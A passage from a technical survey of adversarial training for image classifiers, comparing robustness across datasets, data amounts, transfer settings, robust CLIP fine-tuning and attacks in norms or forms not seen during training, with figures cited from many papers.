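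On CIFAR-10, the selective method reached 38.5% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, against 36.1% for full PGD training. Both figures are low, and fast training brought the same network design to 46.1% under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, after 12 minutes of training on an older graphics card. Until someone compares the selective method with a well-trained baseline under AutoAttack, a single-step method with safeguards against collapse is the better-supported way to save time.

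### Adding noise and a filter

Stalder and colleagues' noise and edge-preserving filter reduces the computing needed by making a smaller network more robust. Ten rounds of the filter take 3.6 million operations, compared with 52 billion for one pass through their largest network.

That network has about half as many weights as the record model and processed less than a third as many images during training. The paper puts the network's training compute at about 35% of the record model's, but the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives only about 15%. The network scored 73.0% under the averaging version of AutoAttack, 0.7 percentage points below the record.

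The noise and filter account for only part of this, because Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached 71.4% without them, using the same design and training length. The noise and filter therefore add 1.6 points for the large network, compared with 4.1 for the smallest.

The large network's clean accuracy is 2.9 points lower with the noise and filter than without them, although Stalder and colleagues attribute most of that gap to small differences in training and to using a third as many artificial pictures. The noise also stays on after training, so the classifier can classify the same picture differently on different runs.

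## How the result depends on the dataset

Most of the figures so far come from CIFAR-10 and are a poor guide to what adversarial training will achieve on other images. Critics who call the method dataset-specific may mean that the same recipe gives different robustness on different data, that robustness needs more training data than ordinary accuracy does, or that robustness learned on one dataset only partly transfers to another. All three claims are true to some degree, but they are supported by different evidence and need different remedies.

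### The same recipe on different pictures

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained the same large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the same loss, budget and number of epochs, and 50 million artificial pictures for each dataset. RobustBench lists the robust accuracy as 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. Other methods show a similar gap. Adversarial weight perturbation, for example, scores 56.17% and 28.86% with a smaller network.

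About half of the 28-point gap in robust accuracy arises because CIFAR-100 is harder to classify even without an attack. The CIFAR-10 model has 93.25% clean accuracy and remains correct on about 76% of those correctly classified images under attack. If the same share held for the CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.22% clean accuracy, its robust accuracy would be 57.0%. Its actual robust accuracy is 14 points lower because the attack makes 43% of its correct answers wrong, compared with 24% for the CIFAR-10 model.

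Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller network on three datasets, using a million artificial pictures for each and nearly the same settings. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Dataset | Categories | Real training pictures per category | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 91.1% | 63.4% | 70% |
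| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 68.1% | 35.7% | 52% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 53.6% | 23.4% | 44% |

These differences are far larger than the variation between training runs. Five repeats on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

More categories give the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, 99 on CIFAR-100 compared with 9 on CIFAR-10. The categories in CIFAR-100 are also more alike. Maples and oaks are separate categories, for example, so a small change may be enough to erase the evidence for one or the other. Both datasets have 50,000 training pictures, so CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many for each category.

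The number of categories seems to have only a small effect on robust accuracy. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and another on a random half of its categories, with the same number of pictures per category. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 22.8% with 100 categories and 25.2% with 50, while the same method gave 45.8% on CIFAR-10. Halving the categories also halved the total number of pictures, which may have hidden some of the benefit of having fewer categories.

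More pictures per category did not close the gap either. With the same large WideResNet and no added pictures, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reached 57.1% on CIFAR-10 and 30.0% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues used 50 million artificial pictures and scored about 13 points higher on each dataset, so the gap stayed about the same. This test is imperfect because the CIFAR-100 generator learned from only 500 real pictures per category. Still, the two results together suggest that similarity between categories accounts for much of the extra vulnerability.

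The gap persists in newer networks. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on synthetic images and reached 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, above the best known result on RobustBench, but 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 82.45%, 7 points above the WideResNet's, but their robust accuracy was only 1.4 points higher.

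A dataset with higher clean accuracy can have lower robust accuracy. SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, is easier than CIFAR-10 for an ordinary classifier. With 50 million artificial pictures and the smaller WideResNet, Wang and colleagues reached 95.6% clean accuracy on SVHN and 92.3% on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy was lower on SVHN, at 64.0% compared with 67.2% on CIFAR-10.

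### Altering the pictures but not their meaning

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, kept the task fixed and changed only the distribution of brightness values. They applied this formula to every value x, on a scale from 0 to 1:

```
new value = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2
```

At p = 2 the picture stays the same. Larger values of p push each pixel towards black or full brightness, so that at p = 4 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72. Smaller values of p pull each pixel towards mid-grey. People can still recognise the pictures. Ding and colleagues trained and tested new networks on each version, using the same budget of 8/255 throughout.

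| Version of CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| p = 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Ordinary accuracy varies by about two points, while robust accuracy more than doubles. Blurring MNIST digits had the opposite effect on robust accuracy. The strongest blur lowered it from 95.1% to 83.1%, but lowered ordinary accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%.

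These tests used PGD and predate AutoAttack by a year, so some of the robust accuracies may be too high. But proven bounds also support the main finding. Ding and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits rounded to pure black and white and proved that its robust error was at most 3.0%. On the original digits, the same method could only prove a bound of 37.7%.

Suppose, for example, that an input consists of 3,072 independent values, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. In one task, the category depends on whether the first value exceeds one half. The attacker can change the answer only if that value is already within 8/255 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. In another task, the category depends on whether the sum of the values exceeds 1,536. The sum has a standard deviation of 16, and the attacker can shift it by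 96, so the attacker can change almost every answer. Both tasks have a perfect classifier for unaltered inputs.

Ding and colleagues tried to find out which property of real images affects robustness. Robust accuracy hardly changed when they let the attack push pixels outside the normal brightness range. This suggests that it makes little difference that saturated pixels, which are at the edge of that range, can normally be moved in only one direction. Greater distance between categories goes with greater robustness, but it cannot be the whole explanation. When they rescaled three versions of MNIST to have the same distance between categories, robustness still differed, at 89.6% for the blurred digits, 94.9% for the original ones and 98.5% for the black-and-white ones.

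Adding a saturation step in front of a classifier would not give the same protection, because the attacker in these experiments changed pictures that were already saturated. An attacker who changes the picture before saturation can make a mid-grey pixel lighter or darker, and saturation then magnifies the change.

A different camera or preprocessing step can change an image's brightness, and brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 changed robust accuracy substantially while hardly affecting ordinary accuracy. The choice of benchmark also matters. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, ordinary training gave 92.7% accuracy, and adversarial training gave 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to their edges, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3% and robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

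### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d features:

```
x = y · θ + noise,   where the noise in each feature has standard deviation σ
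```

The learner has to estimate the unknown list θ. Suppose d is 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 3.7, so each feature is mostly noise. A learner with one training example can use it, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. By the arithmetic for linear classifiers given earlier, this classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new examples. If an attacker may change each feature by 0.4, its accuracy falls to about 20%. Averaging two training examples raises robust accuracy to about 70%, and averaging four raises it to about 99%.

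The classifier's weights contain noise from the training example. On new examples, the errors this noise causes mostly cancel, but an attacker can exploit every weight at once. Averaging over more training examples shrinks the noisy part of each weight and leaves the useful part.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the gap grows with the number of features. If σ is at most a small constant times the fourth root of d, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy takes on the order of ε²√d examples, and every learning method needs at least about that number divided by log d. A better algorithm or a larger network therefore cannot remove the gap in this model.

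Robustness does not always require extra data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every feature is +1 or −1 and noise flips some of them. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single training example is enough for robustness. MNIST is close to this case, which helps explain why researchers trained robust networks on it so early. Adding a rounding-like layer sharply reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust training, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

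Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on different-sized subsets of real image datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the subsets grew. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy stopped rising at 27,000 training images on MNIST, but was still rising with the full training set on CIFAR-10.

More training data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for two simple theoretical models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, at least until the training set reaches a certain size. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases where more data makes a robust classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. In experiments on photographs, however, extra images have so far mostly improved accuracy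 on both unaltered and adversarial inputs.

### Unlabelled and artificial pictures

Much of the extra data can be unlabelled, since a penalty like the one in TRADES does not use labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) showed in theory and in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that more unlabelled images can make a network more robust on new ones.

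Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that unlabelled examples close the gap in Schmidt's model. As the calculation above shows, a classifier built from one labelled example can label new ones almost perfectly, so the learner can average as many as it needs.

The same idea works on photographs. An ordinary network labels a large pool of pictures, and a new network trains adversarially on these and the original ones. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 pictures from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images to CIFAR-10 and beat the previous best robust accuracy by more than 5 points. On SVHN, extra pictures without their labels added 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain with the true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used the same web collection, and its CIFAR-10 model scores 56.03%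 on RobustBench. CIFAR-10's own pictures come from this collection, so the added pictures matched them unusually well. Few other datasets have such a large pool from the same source.

Generated images can substitute for additional real images. Wang and colleagues took an existing training recipe and replaced its generated images with images from a better diffusion model. With the smaller WideResNet, one million of the new images gave 63.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as 100 million from the older generator. Scaling experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues later confirmed that the quality of the generated images matters.

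Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of synthetic images. The table shows accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

| Share of artificial pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| All | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Once the generator is trained, the classifier hardly needs the real pictures. The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so it added no new photographs. The most likely reason the artificial pictures help is that a network can memorise 50,000 pictures but not 50 million varied ones. Wang and colleagues found that the artificial pictures eliminated robust overfitting.

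A generator trained only on a small dataset cannot make up for everything the dataset lacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the smaller WideResNet had 21.6% robust accuracy without artificial pictures, 23.4% with pictures from a generator trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone, and 31.3% when the generator had learned from all of ImageNet. Most of the total gain therefore came from photographs outside the dataset. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found that training classifiers to match a generator's internal features also improved robustness on several datasets.

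### Moving a robust network to new data

Someone with little data might prefer to start from a network that is already robust. Salman and colleagues showed that such networks can adapt well to new tasks, but they measured clean accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues measured how much of the robustness carries over. They froze a robust network's features and trained a new last layer on unaltered pictures from another dataset.

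| Source | New dataset | Budget | Clean, after transfer | Robust, after transfer | Robust, if trained adversarially on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.1% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.6% | 11.6% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.3% | 22.7% | 53.1% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.9% | 15.2% | 29.5% |

Networks transferred from ordinary training had practically no robust accuracy, so the robust features did transfer some robustness. But the networks transferred from adversarial training had only about 40% to 50% of the robustness that training on the new dataset would have given. Some robustness is lost even when the two sets of pictures are similar. When Shafahi and colleagues moved a network from one half of CIFAR-100's categories to the other half, robust accuracy was 15.9%, compared with 25.2% on the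 categories it had trained on.

Retraining all the weights on unaltered pictures raises clean accuracy but can destroy robustness. When a network was transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, almost unrestricted retraining gave 89.1% clean and 0.6% robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the new features and the original ones. With a suitable penalty strength, the network reached 79.4% clean and 17.6% robust accuracy. Frozen features gave the same robust accuracy but 7 points less clean accuracy.

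When the new dataset had very few pictures per category, using frozen features from the robust ImageNet network gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on the new dataset. With more pictures per category, starting from that network and continuing adversarial training on the new dataset gave the most robustness.

### Robust versions of CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can classify pictures into categories chosen after training. It learned from 400 million pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for text. To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each category, and CLIP chooses the phrase whose embedding points in the direction closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP gets no training examples from the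 new dataset.

CLIP has no resistance to attacks of the usual size, but adversarial fine-tuning of its picture network can add some. TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, attacks ImageNet pictures and trains the network to match them to the right ImageNet category names. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, argue that this can distort the embeddings for every other category, since the loss never takes them into account. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or text. It keeps the embedding of an attacked picture close to the one that the original CLIP gives the unaltered picture:

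```
loss = max over δ in S of ‖ new embedding of (x + δ) − original embedding of x ‖²
```

A proof shows that if a picture's embedding changes only slightly, so does its match with any phrase, so the fine-tuned model should keep the original CLIP's ability to recognize other categories. Fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

The table shows their results on ImageNet and their average over 13 datasets not used in the fine-tuning. The attack uses both versions of APGD with a budget of 4/255.

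| Model | Fine-tuning budget | ImageNet, clean / robust | Other datasets, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.9% / 0.0% | 73.1% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% / 37.3% | 60.0% / 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% / 16.6% | 67.0% / 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% / 44.3% | 54.2% / 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% / 33.3% | 61.1% / 32.4% |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, where it was trained with labels. On the other datasets, FARE with the larger budget is as robust as TeCoA and 7 points more accurate on unaltered pictures, but it is still 12 points less accurate than the original CLIP.

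Results on individual datasets differ widely from the average. FARE's robust accuracy is 74.4% on STL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals, but 12.5% on flowers and 2.6% on aircraft models. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, clean accuracy falls from 62.6% to 18.3%. The 50.2% robust accuracy on PCAM, a set of tissue pictures with two categories, is no better than guessing. Robustness seems to transfer best to pictures that resemble ImageNet's.

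Later methods have improved on these results, although many of them use a much smaller perturbation budget. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that clean accuracy, averaged over 15 other datasets, was 62.5% for the original CLIP, 58.3% for FARE and 53.6% for TeCoA. The original CLIP's robust accuracy was only 7.9%, even at 1/255. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE, also at 1/255 and under 20-step PGD. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes on captioned web images instead of ImageNet, and its clean accuracy is higher than FARE's on nearly every dataset.

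How well a method works can depend on the fine-tuning data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that a method developed on Tiny-ImageNet gave inferior results with the same set-up on ImageNet.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the source of the lost accuracy by replacing CLIP's layers with FARE's, one after another. Most of the robustness came from the first few layers. On a flower dataset, replacing the deeper layers as well lowered both clean and robust accuracy, which suggests that those layers had adapted too closely to ImageNet. Nie and colleagues therefore left CLIP's weights unchanged. They blurred the picture slightly and mixed a fixed pattern, learned from 2,000 attacked pictures, into the output of the first attention layer.

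Across 16 datasets, their method had 67.0% clean accuracy, compared with 56.2% for FARE and 69.8% for the original CLIP. They also report higher robust accuracy at 4/255, 57.2% against 52.8% for FARE, but their attack was probably too weak. It lowered FARE's accuracy by only 3.4 points, whereas the attack by Schlarmann and colleagues lowered it by 28.7 on a similar group of datasets. Plain PGD also lowered the new method's accuracy more than APGD did, to 53.5%, although APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. The gain in clean accuracy is therefore much better established than the gain in robustness.

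Adversarial training is less dataset-specific with large pretrained models, because one fine-tuned network now gives some protection for categories it never trained on. On CIFAR-10, however, a CLIP model fine-tuned with FARE has 34.6% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, while the best specialised networks exceed 73% against perturbations twice as large. The comparison is rough, because CLIP works on enlarged pictures, which may give the attacker more values to change. Even so, the gap is large enough that anyone who needs high robustness on a particular dataset still has to train for it.

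### What to redo for a new dataset

The first choice for a new dataset is the attack budget, since 8/255 has no special meaning outside the CIFAR datasets. Researchers can attack some of the new pictures at several budgets, have people label the results, and choose a budget at which people still recognise the categories. The camera settings, contrast and preprocessing should already be fixed by then. If any of them changes later, robustness should be measured again, even if clean accuracy has stayed the same.

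The next step is to train an ordinary network of the same design, which shows how much accuracy the robust one loses. Training adversarially on half of the data and then on all of it shows whether robust accuracy is still rising. If it is, it makes sense to look for more pictures before trying a larger network. Unlabelled pictures from the same source are the safest choice. Artificial ones are worth testing too, preferably from a generator trained on more than the new dataset. If there are only a few pictures per category, it is also worth comparing adversarial training with training a new last layer on frozen features from a robust network.

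The training settings also need to be tuned again for the new dataset. Wang and colleagues used a TRADES weight of 5 for the CIFAR datasets, 6 for SVHN and 8 for Tiny-ImageNet, and Wu and colleagues found that their transformer did best on CIFAR-10 with a weight of 3. The last step is to run AutoAttack on test pictures from the new dataset and report the result for each category next to the score from guessing.

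## Attacks that the training did not include

Adversarial training protects a network against one kind of change to an image, up to a fixed size. An attacker can make a larger change, spread it differently over the image, or alter something that no norm measures well, such as the weather in the scene.

### Larger budgets and other norms

Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, researchers test the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The usual ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker can use it to change all 3,072 values by about one brightness step (1/255) each, or to change 24 values by half the range.

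Singh and colleagues trained one of their ImageNet networks against only ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, then attacked it in all three norms.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 66.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255, as in training | 56.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 6/255 | 43.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 30.4% |
| ℓ2 | 2 | 49.1% |
| ℓ1 | 75 | 23.3% |

Robustness declines steadily as attacks exceed the training budget, and training for a larger budget adds little. After 25 more epochs at 8/255, a network of the same design reached 33.2% accuracy under attack at that budget, a gain of 2.8 points, but its clean accuracy was 4.2 points lower.

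The network's design affects accuracy more under the other norms than under the norm used in training. The more gradual first layer described earlier added less than a point to a small convolutional network's ℓ∞ accuracy, but it raised ℓ2 accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% and ℓ1 accuracy from 14.9% to 24.5%, for reasons Singh and colleagues could not explain.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 test pictures. For each network, the table gives the lower of two scores, one from AutoAttack and one from their own set of attacks.

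| Norm used in training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (Wang and colleagues) | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

The ℓ∞-trained networks resist ℓ2 attacks of the usual size well but fail against ℓ1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) also found that ℓ∞-trained models from RobustBench are weakest against ℓ1 attacks. The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same research group, and the ℓ2-trained one is much more robust overall.

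### Why protection in one norm leaves gaps

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every change inside a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows every change inside a ball. The centre of the cube is 0.031 from the middle of each face and 1.74 from each corner. The ball has the same centre and a radius of 0.5, so it extends past every face of the cube but falls far short of the corners. To contain the whole ball, the cube would need a half-width of 0.5, which is far too large a budget to be useful.

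The ℓ2 ball and the ℓ∞ cube still overlap where a change is spread over the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, about a fifth of random changes of ℓ2 length 0.5 fit inside the cube, which helps to explain the good ℓ2 results there. That length is less than a third of the distance to a corner of the cube. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 3, which is about half the distance to a corner of the 4/255 cube. One ImageNet network had 45.2% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 4.8% under the ℓ2 attack.

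The linear classifier described earlier shows why ℓ1 is the weak point. An ℓ1 attacker concentrates on the values with the largest weights, so the margin falls by the budget times the largest weight. Suppose one classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and another has 24 weights of size 0.113 and zeros elsewhere. Both weight vectors have the same ℓ2 length, so the usual ℓ2 attack lowers both margins by 0.28. The ℓ∞ attack lowers the first margin by 0.96 and the second by only 0.09, while the ℓ1 attack lowers the first by 0.12 and the second by 1.36. ℓ∞ training therefore favours the second classifier, which is more vulnerable to the ℓ1 attack.

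### Snow, fog, stickers and colour

Many realistic alterations fit none of these shapes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defenders are not allowed to use in training. Each attack has adjustable quantities, such as the brightness of every snowflake or how far a smooth distortion shifts each pixel. PGD searches over these quantities instead of the pixel values. The overall score is the average accuracy under eight attacks, three of which appear in the table.

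| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Elastic distortion | Snow | Coloured polygons | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% | 30.2% | 2.5% | 22.3% |
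| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% | 14.2% | 46.2% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training helps against attacks it did not include, but much less than against the attack used in training. DINOv2, a large transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, has the highest average score against these unforeseen attacks. The comparison shows that a high ℓ∞ score is a poor guide to how well a network handles them. DINOv2 differs from the other networks in size and data, so its lead does not show that adversarial training is the worse method.

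Stronger augmentation can also help. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, which blends training pictures with patterned images. Average accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.4%.

An earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), includes fog among its six unforeseen attacks. A score of 100 means that a network does as well as the best networks trained against that attack. The results come from 100 ImageNet categories.

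| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Increasing the ℓ∞ training budget beyond 8/255 makes the network more specialised and lowers both its resistance to unforeseen attacks and its clean accuracy. ℓ2 training with a suitable budget does better on both measures.

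Stickers and other patches exceed the usual budgets by even more. A patch covering 1% of an ImageNet picture can change about 1,500 values by up to the full range, which gives an ℓ2 length of up to 39. Kang and colleagues cite such physical attacks on stop signs and on face recognition, the latter using altered eyeglass frames.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on pictures, half of which carried semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks also learned to cope with masks of other shapes, spacings and opacities. Two masks with new shapes each fooled all three fine-tuned networks on fewer than 16% of pictures, but fooled the ordinary network on 39% and 47%.

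Training on masks in one colour scheme protected the network less well against masks in two others, and training on two schemes left it vulnerable to a third. Clean accuracy was 75% to 77%, against 80% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The experiment is only indirect evidence about PGD training, because the masks were fixed patterns that used no gradients, and it changed the colours of the masks, not those of the pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that shifted the hue and saturation of the pictures themselves and cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to below 10%.

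Image generators now make such changes look natural. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) had a language model suggest edits to a picture's background, weather or surface colours, and an image editor carry them out. The attack succeeded more than half the time against an adversarially trained Inception network, with at most 100 queries per picture. The network is old, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

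### Training against several norms

One remedy is to train on several norms at once. The simplest version attacks each picture in every norm and averages the losses, so using three norms triples the computation needed for the attacks. Multi steepest descent (MSD) runs a single attack, but at each step it tries a move in every norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a method that uses less computation by picking one norm at random for each batch.

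Training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ can also cover the ℓ2 ball between them. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w has a margin m that survives both attacks. The sum of its absolute weights is then at most m/ε∞, and its largest weight is at most m/ε₁. The squared length of w never exceeds the product of those two quantities, so

```
‖w‖₂ ≤ m / √(ε∞ · ε₁)
safe ℓ2 budget = √(ε∞ · ε₁) = √(0.0314 × 12) ≈ 0.61
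```

This is more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The argument is only a heuristic for deep networks, but extreme-norm adversarial training is based on it and trains on just these two norms.

Researchers usually judge such methods by union accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under the attacks in every norm. As *S2O* (2026) points out, this cannot exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm. *Generalist++* (2025) instead uses "union" for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, which can be well above zero even when one of them is zero, so readers need to check the definition before comparing results.

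Union accuracies remain low. On CIFAR-100, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 15.2% for MSD and 18.2% for its own method, which sends each picture to a suitable mixture of specialised subnetworks. On 100 ImageNet categories, the figures are 35.8% and 39.7%.

Multi-norm training gives less robustness in each norm than training on that norm alone. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, the network trained on all three norms has 35.5% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, 22 points less than the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 is more robust than the three-norm network in all three norms. The training recipes also differed, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the norms alone, but they show that multi-norm training needs to be compared with a good single-norm recipe.

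Multi-norm training may also help against unforeseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues report that one such method raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark from 21.4% to 51.1%. But an ℓ2-trained network of the same design scores 45.8% elsewhere in the paper, so the gain from multi-norm training may be closer to 5 points than 30.

### Training with a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues (2021) replaced the norm with an estimate of how different two pictures look to people. Their perceptual adversarial training compares the activations that the two pictures produce in the hidden layers of an image classifier. If φ(x) is the list of those activations for picture x, the inner attack solves

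```
max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y),   subject to ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε
```

A single budget can then cover noise, slight distortions and colour changes. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet categories. Its average accuracy under unforeseen attacks was 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-trained network. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the method's average to 29.5%.

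The attack needs more computation because it repeatedly measures the perceptual distance as it changes the picture. Kaufmann and colleagues used the smaller dataset for this reason. The neural network that computes the distance also has weaknesses of its own, so two pictures with a small distance between them may look different to a person.

### When a network ignores too much

Every method so far trains a network to ignore small changes, but some small changes alter what a picture shows. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues described the resulting error, excessive invariance, which is the opposite of oversensitivity to small changes. They altered handwritten digits slightly so that people read a different digit but robust classifiers kept the original label. Some of those classifiers had a certificate that their label would not change, which in these cases guaranteed that the label was wrong.

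Norms cannot separate harmless changes to an image from meaningful ones. Moving every pixel of an MNIST digit up or down by 0.3 gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of 8.4, and people can usually still read the digit. Adding a white bar ten pixels long and two pixels thick can turn a 1 into a 7 with a change of only about 4.5, so a network whose output stayed the same under every change up to 8.4 would still classify that 7 as a 1.

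The standard test counts this mistake as correct, because it keeps the original label for every change within the budget. Measuring the error requires people to label the altered pictures. Researchers should report how often people change their answer while the network keeps its old one.

### Choosing a budget for an unknown attacker

Training at the largest budget that training can handle is a poor default, because it lowers accuracy on both clean pictures and unforeseen attacks. People's judgements set the upper limit, as they do for a new dataset. Below that limit, it makes sense to train networks at several budgets and to include ℓ2 training, or ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together. Training on ℓ∞ alone suits cases where the attacker can only make slight changes spread over the whole picture.

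The choice between those networks should depend on how they perform against attacks that the training did not include. ImageNet-UA usefully separates eleven attacks for tuning a defence from eight others for the final score. Attacks that are more likely or more harmful than others should count for more in the average.

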